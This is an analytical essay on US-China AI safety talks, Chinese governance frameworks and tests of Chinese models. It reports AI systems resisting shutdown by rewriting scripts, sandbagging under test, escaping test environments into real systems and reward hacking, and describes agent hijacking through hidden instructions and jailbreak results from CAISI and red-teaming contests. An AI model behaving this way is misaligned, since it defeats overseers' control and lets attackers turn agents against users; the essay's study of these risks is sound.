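*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, advises "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". R Street welcomes dialogue but fears that it will drift into limits that only the United States obeys, and it cites two treaties as warnings. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the tonnage of their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, after the others had planned their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

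In both cases, R Street argues, it was hard to check what others were doing and easy to break the rules, and the problem is worse with AI because "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage". Inspectors can measure a ship, but a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, and research that obeys a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it. Even if Chinese concern is sincere, Beijing would have trouble proving that it was keeping its word, and so would the United States.

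McGuire agrees that nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects China to comply once the American lead is long enough, because it would fear that better American models would catch it cheating. He doesn't explain how better models would find a hidden training run.

R Street's examples show the danger of depending on a rival's restraint, so they are a strong argument against treaties that limit how powerful models can become. They are a much weaker argument against the proposals that Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander make. If the United States tests whether its own models could help someone make biological weapons because it wants to prevent an attack at home, it loses little when China doesn't do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject a process in which one side makes concessions in return for the other's action. R Street itself recommends crisis channels, voluntary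 norms and discussion of military AI, so its practical advice differs from theirs mostly in tone.

### The Chinese fear of containment

Many Chinese analysts think Washington is the one using safety as a bargaining position. Sullivan says Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Before the new round of talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety could become another way to contain China's technological rise. In remarks in July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a common Chinese complaint about export controls.

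Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in unofficial talks, describes the reasoning behind this suspicion. Some Chinese observers see a pattern in which the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its lead in a technology is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. Others ask why the United States should lead the discussion when it has no comprehensive AI law, or why it doesn't slow its own laboratories first if it is so afraid. American participants answer that state laws and existing consumer protection rules already apply to AI, and that a catastrophe that began in the United States would soon reach China.

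The suspicion of containment has some basis. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to chips and expertise partly because of fears about artificial general intelligence and the belief that the first country to build it would dominate permanently. Some of the worries that led Washington to seek safety talks thus also led it to restrict China. McGuire's plan would confirm the suspicion almost exactly, since he openly wants to use a longer American lead to make Beijing accept limits. But Beijing can also use the charge of containment whenever it wants the controls lifted or doesn't want to discuss its own companies' safety practices.

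Chinese experts have their own version of R Street's objection. They doubt that American promises will last, because Congress or the next president could undo an agreement after China had made real concessions. Some also worry that joint model tests would let American intelligence agencies collect information about Chinese companies. They would probably not accept close inspection of a model's weights, code and training data, but promises would be hard to check without it. These concerns suggest that China might also refuse the verification that R Street treats as a reason for America not to sign.

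China reacted similarly to the American calls for slower development in September 2026. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Beijing rejected "fearmongering" and that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks that did not mention human extinction. Chen put threats to social stability first and cyber threats second, and called for global cooperation that did not let one country monopolise AI. His list weakens the argument that Beijing exaggerates its fear of runaway AI to gain leverage, and supports the view that its security officials have other priorities.

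The two suspicions conflict most directly over open-weight models. Bessent said the new talks were meant to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Almost all leading Chinese models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest that the two countries instead work on making open models safer, since users can alter a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to prevent this.

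## Does concern about frontier risk reach Chinese leaders and rules?

Some critics read Chinese talk of safety as censorship and others as a bargaining position. Both readings would be harder to defend if the authorities had written frontier risk into binding rules for Chinese companies. The official texts that cover frontier risk most fully are the three versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee has updated every September since 2024, and none of them is binding. But each version revises the one before, so readers can compare them to see which dangers the regulator's advisers have come to take more seriously.

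### Three versions of one framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to help carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Version 2.0 came out a year later. TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) from 新华网, the state news agency's website. TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

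The passages on loss of control have changed most. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, identifies this as the first explicit scenario of its kind in a Chinese framework. In 2025 the drafters added that AI might reach that point through a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. They also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

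By 2026 TC260 was describing some of these dangers as having already happened. A boxed passage in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of unexpected autonomous behaviour. Some models refused an instruction to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of a closed test environment and intruded into real systems to improve their scores. The passage names no developers, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, by escaped OpenAI agents. The preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that whether it will outrun human foresight and control needs watching.

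Zheng Nanning, a scientist and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, a year before the preface, he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Zheng may have had nothing to do with the preface, since scientists elsewhere had made the same argument for years. Still, he and the people drafting for China's internet regulator described the danger in nearly the same terms.

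Version 1.0 already listed the risk that AI would make biological and chemical weapons easier to build. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find a deeper discussion in version 2.0, which described how terrorists might obtain dangerous knowledge from a model that looks up documents as it answers. The drafters proposed keeping sensitive data from these fields out of the training material. Sheehan and Singer call this discussion perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

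Version 3.0 puts more weight on cyberattacks. Its preface mentions automated attacks and self-improving systems but not weapons, although its principles call for research towards common guidelines on catastrophic risks. The section on cyberattacks describes attackers who only need to give instructions in plain language, and agents that start attacks on their own while carrying out a legitimate task.

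Sheehan and Singer consider version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models. Its drafters feared that flaws in a base model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". Their only remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. TC260 is blunter in version 3.0, warning that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. In the same paragraph, it criticises closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. These criticisms apply to both countries' industries, since the leading American developers keep their models closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly do not.

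The requests to developers have also become more specific. Version 2.0 introduced risk grades based on application, level of intelligence and scale of use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five grades, from low to extremely serious. Version 2.0 also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Version 3.0 adds an appendix on managing agents, which OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares to a personnel system. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves high-risk actions, and the operator revokes the agent's credentials when it is retired.

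Engineers could follow those instructions, but nobody yet reliably checks whether they have. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report republished by 央广网, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks. In it, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a data centre under the CAC, admitted that China still lacked regular professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and weak model guardrails.

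Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, said in a television interview that the framework is not mandatory law but that regulators can judge companies against it. The local news site 杭州网 republished the interview as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Companies therefore cannot formally fail the framework, but it probably has real influence over those that need the CAC's approval for other things.

The text also gives sceptics material. Its drafters call the promotion of AI innovation "the first priority" and list foreign export controls, which can cut off chips and software, among the "inherent" safety risks of AI. OhmyNews reports that the document lists "cognitive warfare" and illegal content that threatens ideological security alongside the catastrophic risks. The document that includes the shutdown scripts therefore also contains material on Colville's point about political control and McGuire's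 about chips.

### Sheehan and Singer on the second version

Sheehan and Singer ask whom TC260 wrote the framework for. A framework written mainly for Chinese ministries and companies is more likely to reflect what officials think and will do next than one written mainly for foreigners, which would be part of China's diplomacy.

There is evidence that TC260's framework was aimed at both foreign and domestic audiences. The drafters said that version 1.0 was meant to carry out Xi's international initiative, and TC260 published official English translations of both versions. But it released version 2.0 at the cybersecurity week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a different plan for spreading AI. TC260 also moved quickly on domestic standards. It issued a draft plan for AI standards four months after version 1.0, and ten days after version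 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main audience was domestic. They expect China to turn the framework into binding standards much faster than the United States has done with a similar voluntary document from its own standards institute.

Sheehan and Singer are less sure which risks will end up in binding rules. The framework covers nearly thirty, and its drafters do not say which matter most. Control of politically sensitive content had driven the binding rules until then, and Sheehan and Singer thought this unlikely to change. The finished standards they mention concern the labelling of AI-generated content. These are good evidence that TC260's plans become rules, but labelling was already close to the CAC's usual work, so they are weak evidence on whether a passage on pathogens would become a rule too. Their strongest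 evidence on extreme risks comes from Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who in a Chinese explainer called the framework's attention to such risks one of its most important updates.

The audience for version 3.0 is harder to identify. TC260 released it at the cybersecurity week, as before, but this time Xi was about to visit Trump in Washington. The next day a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, cited it when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The annual schedule is enough to explain the date, and an appendix on revoking an agent's credentials seems unlikely to have been written for a summit. But the government evidently found the document useful abroad after its release.

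### Low on the list

The best evidence that frontier risk remains marginal comes from CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. In a November 2025 report, CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to Concordia AI. It put severe harms that current systems already cause first and gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in general AI "medium-low" because, although the harm would be very severe, it was unlikely soon and the technology was immature. CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

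The ranking carries more weight than one institute's opinion because, according to ChinAI, the authors also had ties to the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the China AI Industry Alliance. Concordia was surprised that the report did not discuss biological or nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had warned about it at the Shanghai conference four months earlier.

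CAICT took cyber risk much more seriously. In the same report it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Testers without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT rated nine of the models as medium risk and two as high. It also observed that foreign safety tests tend to check for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones mostly check compliance with domestic law, policy and values, a contrast Colville also draws.

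In November 2025, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low ranking but did not dismiss it, and would presumably rank it higher if it became more likely. In September 2026, TC260 described models resisting shutdown and breaking out of tests as reported events. The two documents cover somewhat different risks, since CAICT had in mind a self-aware general AI and an agent that cheats in a test is a much smaller problem. Still, the judgement that loss of control could wait looked weaker than it had ten months earlier.

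Party doctrine is a more lasting obstacle. Chinese advisers have a saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. By that logic, a rule that held back Chinese models would itself be a security risk, so leaders could believe everything Yao and Zheng tell them and still reject it. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and the "first priority" of version 3.0 suggests the same.

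The binding texts of that period contain little about frontier risk. The AI article in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no new duties for developers, as Concordia AI noted, and TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies do not explicitly address frontier risks. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that a unified AI law was premature (Concordia AI quotes one saying conditions were "not ripe"). Geopolitechs observed that the academic debate on AI governance seemed to have limited influence on policy. That is hard to reconcile with Sheehan's account of how outsiders shaped the earlier rules, unless the government became less receptive after it issued its rules on generative AI.

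At the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, an expert committee proposed international procedures for halting a model's deployment when someone identifies a catastrophic risk. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI. Concordia AI, which is usually ready to see progress, concluded that experts were still driving the discussion of frontier risk there, rather than the top leadership.

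By contrast, the central government's white paper on arms control from the same month described risks from the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". Concordia thought this was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight that danger. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI, so the drafters may mainly have wanted to advertise a workshop on chemicals that China had just hosted with the international chemical weapons watchdog.

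### What changed in 2026

On 20 March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Its chair is Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security-testing centre. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year: grading AI applications, assessing companies' security capabilities, human-like chat services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list does not include biological weapons, and loss of control would fit only under agents or guardrails. Concordia, which has since joined the group, sees the group's creation as a sign that safety is becoming more important.

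In February, CAICT added a frontier category to its testing benchmark, covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 included only part of the new benchmark. Similarly, according to ChinAI, the first version in April 2024 had tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but by early 2025 CAICT was publishing results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up.

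Agents are the one area where concern about control has begun to turn into requirements. In the spring, several agencies issued warnings in response to OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China. The Standard reports that in May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Tse says would be the first in the world.

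TC260's preparatory report on agents dealt mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. These are operational problems that a bank could soon have with a badly behaved agent. The measures against them, such as limits on autonomy and ways for a human to step in, would also be useful against a more capable system that resisted correction. Concordia AI reads these measures as a sign of some concern about human control. Regulators can therefore make progress on loss of control without deciding whether its extreme form is plausible.

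Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, his first time attending, as Concordia AI noted. He called for close attention to AI's inherent and derivative risks and said that it should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report. Premier Li had said much the same about human control at the conference a year before.

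Xi's choice of terms is more revealing. "Inherent" and "derivative" risks are two of the three risk categories in TC260's framework, and the derivative category was added in version 2.0, so his speechwriters were apparently using the experts' categories. But in version 3.0 the derivative category covers both AI escaping human control and AI's effects on society, the environment and culture, so a listener could not tell which of these Xi had in mind.

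In the same speech Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The day before, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that quickly overtook Anthropic's best system on a coding leaderboard. In August Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260's complaint that nobody can repair every copy of an open model therefore applied to Kimi K3, one of China's most celebrated products.

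On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems. Concordia's newsletter of 10 September reported that the CAC had also flagged biological risks from AI. The CAC is responsible for most of China's binding AI rules, so Wang's warning probably predicts regulation better than a similar one from a scientist. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official in charge of AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation, a different tone from the state media articles of April.

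The AI export controls China is considering concern *anquan* in the sense of national security rather than AI safety. In July, officials discussed with domestic companies whether to license or restrict exports of advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). They also considered making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law. OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), an automated summary, describes the aim as preventing Western acquisition of Chinese technology. The month before these discussions, the United States had blocked foreigners' access to some of Anthropic's newest models.

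The controls had appeared by late October, and Concordia AI summed them up as "not the end of open weight". They matter for frontier risk mainly because a ministry that licenses exports could in principle hold back the release of an open-weight model, which anyone abroad could otherwise download. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, suggests that Beijing may later set different rules for open models according to their risk. Such rules could serve safety or industrial secrecy, depending on what officials test for.

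### What each side would accept as proof

Sheehan and Singer treat frameworks and draft standards as forecasts of regulation, while Colville looks for binding requirements on companies. The mandatory agent standard should eventually test those forecasts. If it takes effect and requires developers to demonstrate that a person can interrupt an agent that resists, those who expect TC260's warnings to become rules will have been right. If it covers only passwords, permissions and data leaks, they will have to explain why three successive frameworks on loss of control produced nothing stronger.

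A sceptic could reasonably also ask for a compulsory test for a dangerous ability, such as help with a pathogen, with a pass mark and an authority that can stop the release of a model that fails. China already has most of what this would require, but for other purposes. The 2025 content standard has a pass mark, and the CAC can delay products. In 2023, companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. But the list of things a model can fail for includes no frontier dangers, and nothing in TC260's priorities for 2026 would add biological weapons to it.

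The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules in April 2026 that partly reflect concern about frontier risk. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed, and experts must review certain high-risk projects a second time. Institutions can review their own projects or use an outside centre, and CAICT and a standards institute have yet to write much of the detail. One test of the rules is whether a committee has ever rejected a large model.

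The Chinese government's power to stop a dangerous AI system seems to exist only in scholars' proposals. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. His proposal suggests that Chinese law does not already provide this authority. His academy's latest outline for a model AI law would also require developers to monitor for catastrophic loss of control. Both proposals depend on a comprehensive AI law, and Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs one.

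Even if a test worked, foreign readers might struggle to tell. CAICT has published its evaluation results without naming the models, so if one failed a test for deception or weapons knowledge, they might learn that a model had failed but not who had developed it or whether the developer had released it anyway.

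## Do Chinese AI companies act on the stated concern?

China's binding rules do not yet require companies to test whether their chatbots will help users with pathogens or resist human control, so companies' work on those dangers is mostly voluntary. A voluntary step that costs money or delays a product is better evidence of concern than a speech. Until recently there was little such evidence, because Chinese developers publish little about their safety work and most Western testers focused on American models.

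Two efforts have since added evidence from opposite starting points. Concordia AI, which thinks China's concern is real, began publishing side-by-side tests of Chinese and foreign models in late 2025. Daniel Remler wrote *Red Lines* (2026) to show how seven Chinese developers threaten American security. Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the case for cooperating with Beijing on shared AI risks "willfully ignorant" of how the Chinese Communist Party uses AI safety. Yet some of his most damaging figures come from Concordia's tests.

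### What the monitoring platform measures

Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Concordia writes in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces the first quarterly report, that it built the platform because developers assess their own models without a common standard or an independent check, and because occasional tests by outsiders do not show whether the danger is growing.

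The tests measure both what a model can do and what it refuses to do. For cyberattacks, according to Remler, the platform uses Cybench, which consists of problems from professional hacking contests, and allows a model 30 interactions. In biology it also asks harmful questions and records how many the model declines to answer. Concordia condenses its results into a risk index. Because danger depends on both ability and refusal, such an index can rise when models become more capable, when their safeguards weaken, or both. A weak model with no safeguards and a powerful one that reliably refuses could both look fairly safe.

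The index rose in the first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, but it stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. A Beijing organisation had little reason to flatter American developers, so this is fairly good evidence that the two companies' safeguards were keeping up with their models' abilities at the time.

Concordia AI reported that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to work on. A developer can collect harmful questions, train the model to decline them and count the refusals. It is much harder to establish whether a model would deceive its operators or resist correction, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Misuse also brings a company bad publicity sooner.

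The finding applies to American as well as Chinese developers, so it is not specific to China. But it contrasts with Chinese official texts, which have given more space to loss of control each year.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the platform, so it is safer to treat the result as a warning about mid-2026 models than as a measure of how fast models had changed. The misuse safeguards that Concordia had praised in May did not keep its indices from rising.

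### A framework without a company behind it

Unlike a risk index, the framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in July 2025 is meant to define when a developer should stop. It identifies seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI that carries out AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

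The framework sets two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of danger that the framework defines as intolerable. If a model stays below the yellow line, its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. If the model falls between the two lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who gets access. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. The framework's guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve in step with capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph of the two.

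In the tests that accompanied the framework, every recent model fell in the green or yellow zone and none crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 update, examined agents interacting in an environment called Moltbook and found that the interaction might not make them less safe. Shanghai AI Lab has therefore used the framework, but mainly to measure models, and testing other developers' models against a red line is a much smaller commitment than promising to halt work on its own.

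There is little sign that any Chinese company has committed to a policy for severe AI risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American testing organisation METR, lists 12 developers that have published such policies. Nine are American, and the others are Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by international experts, also counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. No Chinese company was on METR's list, even though a Chinese framework was available to copy.

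### Seven developers

Remler picked Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as China's leading developers, though his summary lists Baidu in place of ByteDance, apparently by mistake. He argues that American officials should focus more on what Chinese models can do and less on how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack on its own is dangerous whether or not an American model could do it better.

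Remler's strongest evidence on company conduct concerns biology. He used Concordia's platform to compare how often successive models from the same company refused harmful questions. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan models, from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao models, and from 34% to less than 1% for MiniMax's models. Remler links these declines to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The companies had apparently not carried their safeguards over to these models.

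Refusal rates recovered only after public tests had exposed the problem, and Remler concludes that the companies were patching their models to improve published scores. The timing fits his explanation, though the companies could also have found the problem themselves. If he is right, public testing led the companies to make their models safer even though they cared only about their scores.

He overstates the case elsewhere. He writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing to address" biological risks, but on the same page he reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse harmful biological questions at high rates. He also writes that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentions testing for biological risks. His note cites only the documents for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, and a company may test without publishing. Still, American developers routinely describe such tests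 when they release a model, and a Chinese company with good results would have good reason to do the same.

In cybersecurity, Remler found that DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful requests less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. R1 came out in January 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, so part of the gap between them may reflect later progress in safeguards. He also cites a Stanford transparency index that scored Alibaba and DeepSeek below Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, partly because the two Chinese companies disclosed too little about security testing.

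Another of Remler's comparisons shows Chinese companies making steadier changes to their models' political content. A US government test measured how many Communist Party talking points appeared in models' answers to 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. DeepSeek's score in Chinese rose from 9.3% for the original R1 to 25.7% for the revised version four months later. Remler acknowledges that some of the increase could have come unintentionally from the training data. But regulators check chatbots for political content before release and do not check for biological weapons risks, so a company that simply followed the rules would produce roughly the pattern he found.

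Remler deliberately leaves out most of the subject of loss of control, because uncontrolled behaviour is not unique to Chinese systems. Concordia found no progress in this area, which is the one that matters most to the scientists who signed the warnings about extinction.

### Twelve times more likely to do what?

Remler writes in the summary that DeepSeek-based agents are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. The test behind this figure measured something narrower than willingness to help a criminal who asks, although a reader could easily interpret it that way.

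The figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Part of it tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents running on R1-0528, the revised version of R1, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models CAISI tested. In the simulated environment, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software or passed on login details.

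CAISI got this result with R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested. In a related test, which used a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The multiple depends on the task and the comparison. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send out users' login codes in 37% of the hijacking tests, against 4% for American models, or about nine times as often. Remler mentions a different test, in which almost 77% of attempts to slip instructions into R1 succeeded, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1-preview, or less than three times as often. A ratio also grows quickly when the better model's failure rate is close to zero, so "12 times" doesn't show how often either model fails.

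CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, so its results leave out any protections that DeepSeek adds in its own app or online service. This is a fair test for a business that downloads the same bare model, but a less fair test of the two companies' efforts if American models come with extra protections. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that, in later tests, the agency reached closed American models through cloud services, with the safeguards that the public gets, and ran Chinese models on its own servers.

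The figure also described an older model. Remler used the present tense in June 2026, about a year after DeepSeek released R1-0528, but DeepSeek had since released V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, but measured only its abilities and cost, so V4 Pro could be more or less resistant to hijacking than R1-0528. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 only about two months behind, which is a good reason not to rely on developers' own results for safety either.

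The 2025 results need some care because of their political setting. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI was evaluating Chinese models on a presidential instruction, and its parent department also oversees export controls. None of this makes the measurements wrong, and a later CAISI test of a Chinese model was considerably more favorable.

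### A better result for Z.ai

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. CAISI published its assessment on 8 July, a few weeks after Remler's report. The assessment's hijacking test placed agents in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. For each of four malicious tasks, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks and tried it on new cases. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

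CAISI also used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack, so it supports a ranking better than a precise rate. CAISI had earlier warned that a system that withstands familiar attacks may have other weaknesses, and that testing with repeated attempts is more realistic.

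The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. Security researchers do similar work for legitimate reasons, so refusing would not always be right, but complying would also help attackers who hide their aims. In biology, the model answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

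CAISI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had released it, with its safeguards intact. The results therefore show how easily someone could misuse the model through ordinary requests, but they understate what a determined person could do.

Z.ai itself reported no results for cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. The company had evidently worked to make its model harder to hijack, because the result is too good to be an accident. But customers want agents that do not leak their passwords, so a developer could do that work for commercial reasons alone. The weaker biological safeguards are a better guide to how much a company worries about catastrophe, because few customers would notice them. They suggest that Z.ai had done more than its Chinese competitors but less than the American companies.

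Hijacking remains an unsolved problem everywhere. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that failure rates differed sharply between models and that the more capable models were not always safer.

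### Company steps in autumn 2026

Between September and late October 2026, Concordia AI reported several steps by Chinese companies that went beyond signing commitments. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages instead of to everyone at once. ByteDance set up a safety department. Moonshot curbed the use of its Kimi models for offensive cyber operations, and DeepSeek worked on reward hacking, in which an AI agent learns to get a high score in training without doing the intended task.

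Z.ai's step is the most interesting because it concerns the moment when an open-weight developer gives up control of a model. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model came out, too late to affect the release. A staged release gives outsiders time to test a model before the weights are public, and the company time to fix what they find. Its value depends on who gets early access and whether the company would change its plan after a bad result. Z.ai also has a commercial reason to stage a release, since it can sell access to a model while nobody else can run it.

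Moonshot can block an account that uses its service to attack somebody's network. But anyone can download Kimi K3, and Moonshot cannot block people who run their own copy. If its new limits apply only to its service, they will probably stop careless users more often than skilled ones. American companies with closed models can watch all their users, which makes the same kind of limit more effective and gives them more responsibility when it fails.

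A safety department is the easiest of these steps to announce and the hardest to judge from outside, because outsiders would need to know its budget, its staff and, above all, whether it can delay a product. In December 2024, a ByteDance subsidiary promised to appoint a safety team, so the department partly carries out an earlier commitment. DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is closer to the scientists' worries, because an agent that cheats on its task is a small-scale example of a system pursuing something other than what people asked for. Reward hacking also makes coding assistants less useful, so companies that sell them have a commercial reason to reduce it.

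A company might take all four steps because it fears catastrophe, because it expects regulation, or both. The CAC's warning about escaping models and TC260's third framework, both in September, gave the companies a clear signal of what the regulator might ask for next. Western companies have similarly mixed motives for their safety policies.

American developers had a longer record by then and, on paper, a much better one. They had published policies with thresholds, described dangerous-capability tests in documents released with new models, and submitted to outside testing. But those policies have serious weaknesses, partly because a company that can move a threshold is less bound by its promise to pause there. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without clear justification and kept discretion at key decision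 points. It also describes the basic information that companies use to manage risk as underdeveloped across the industry.

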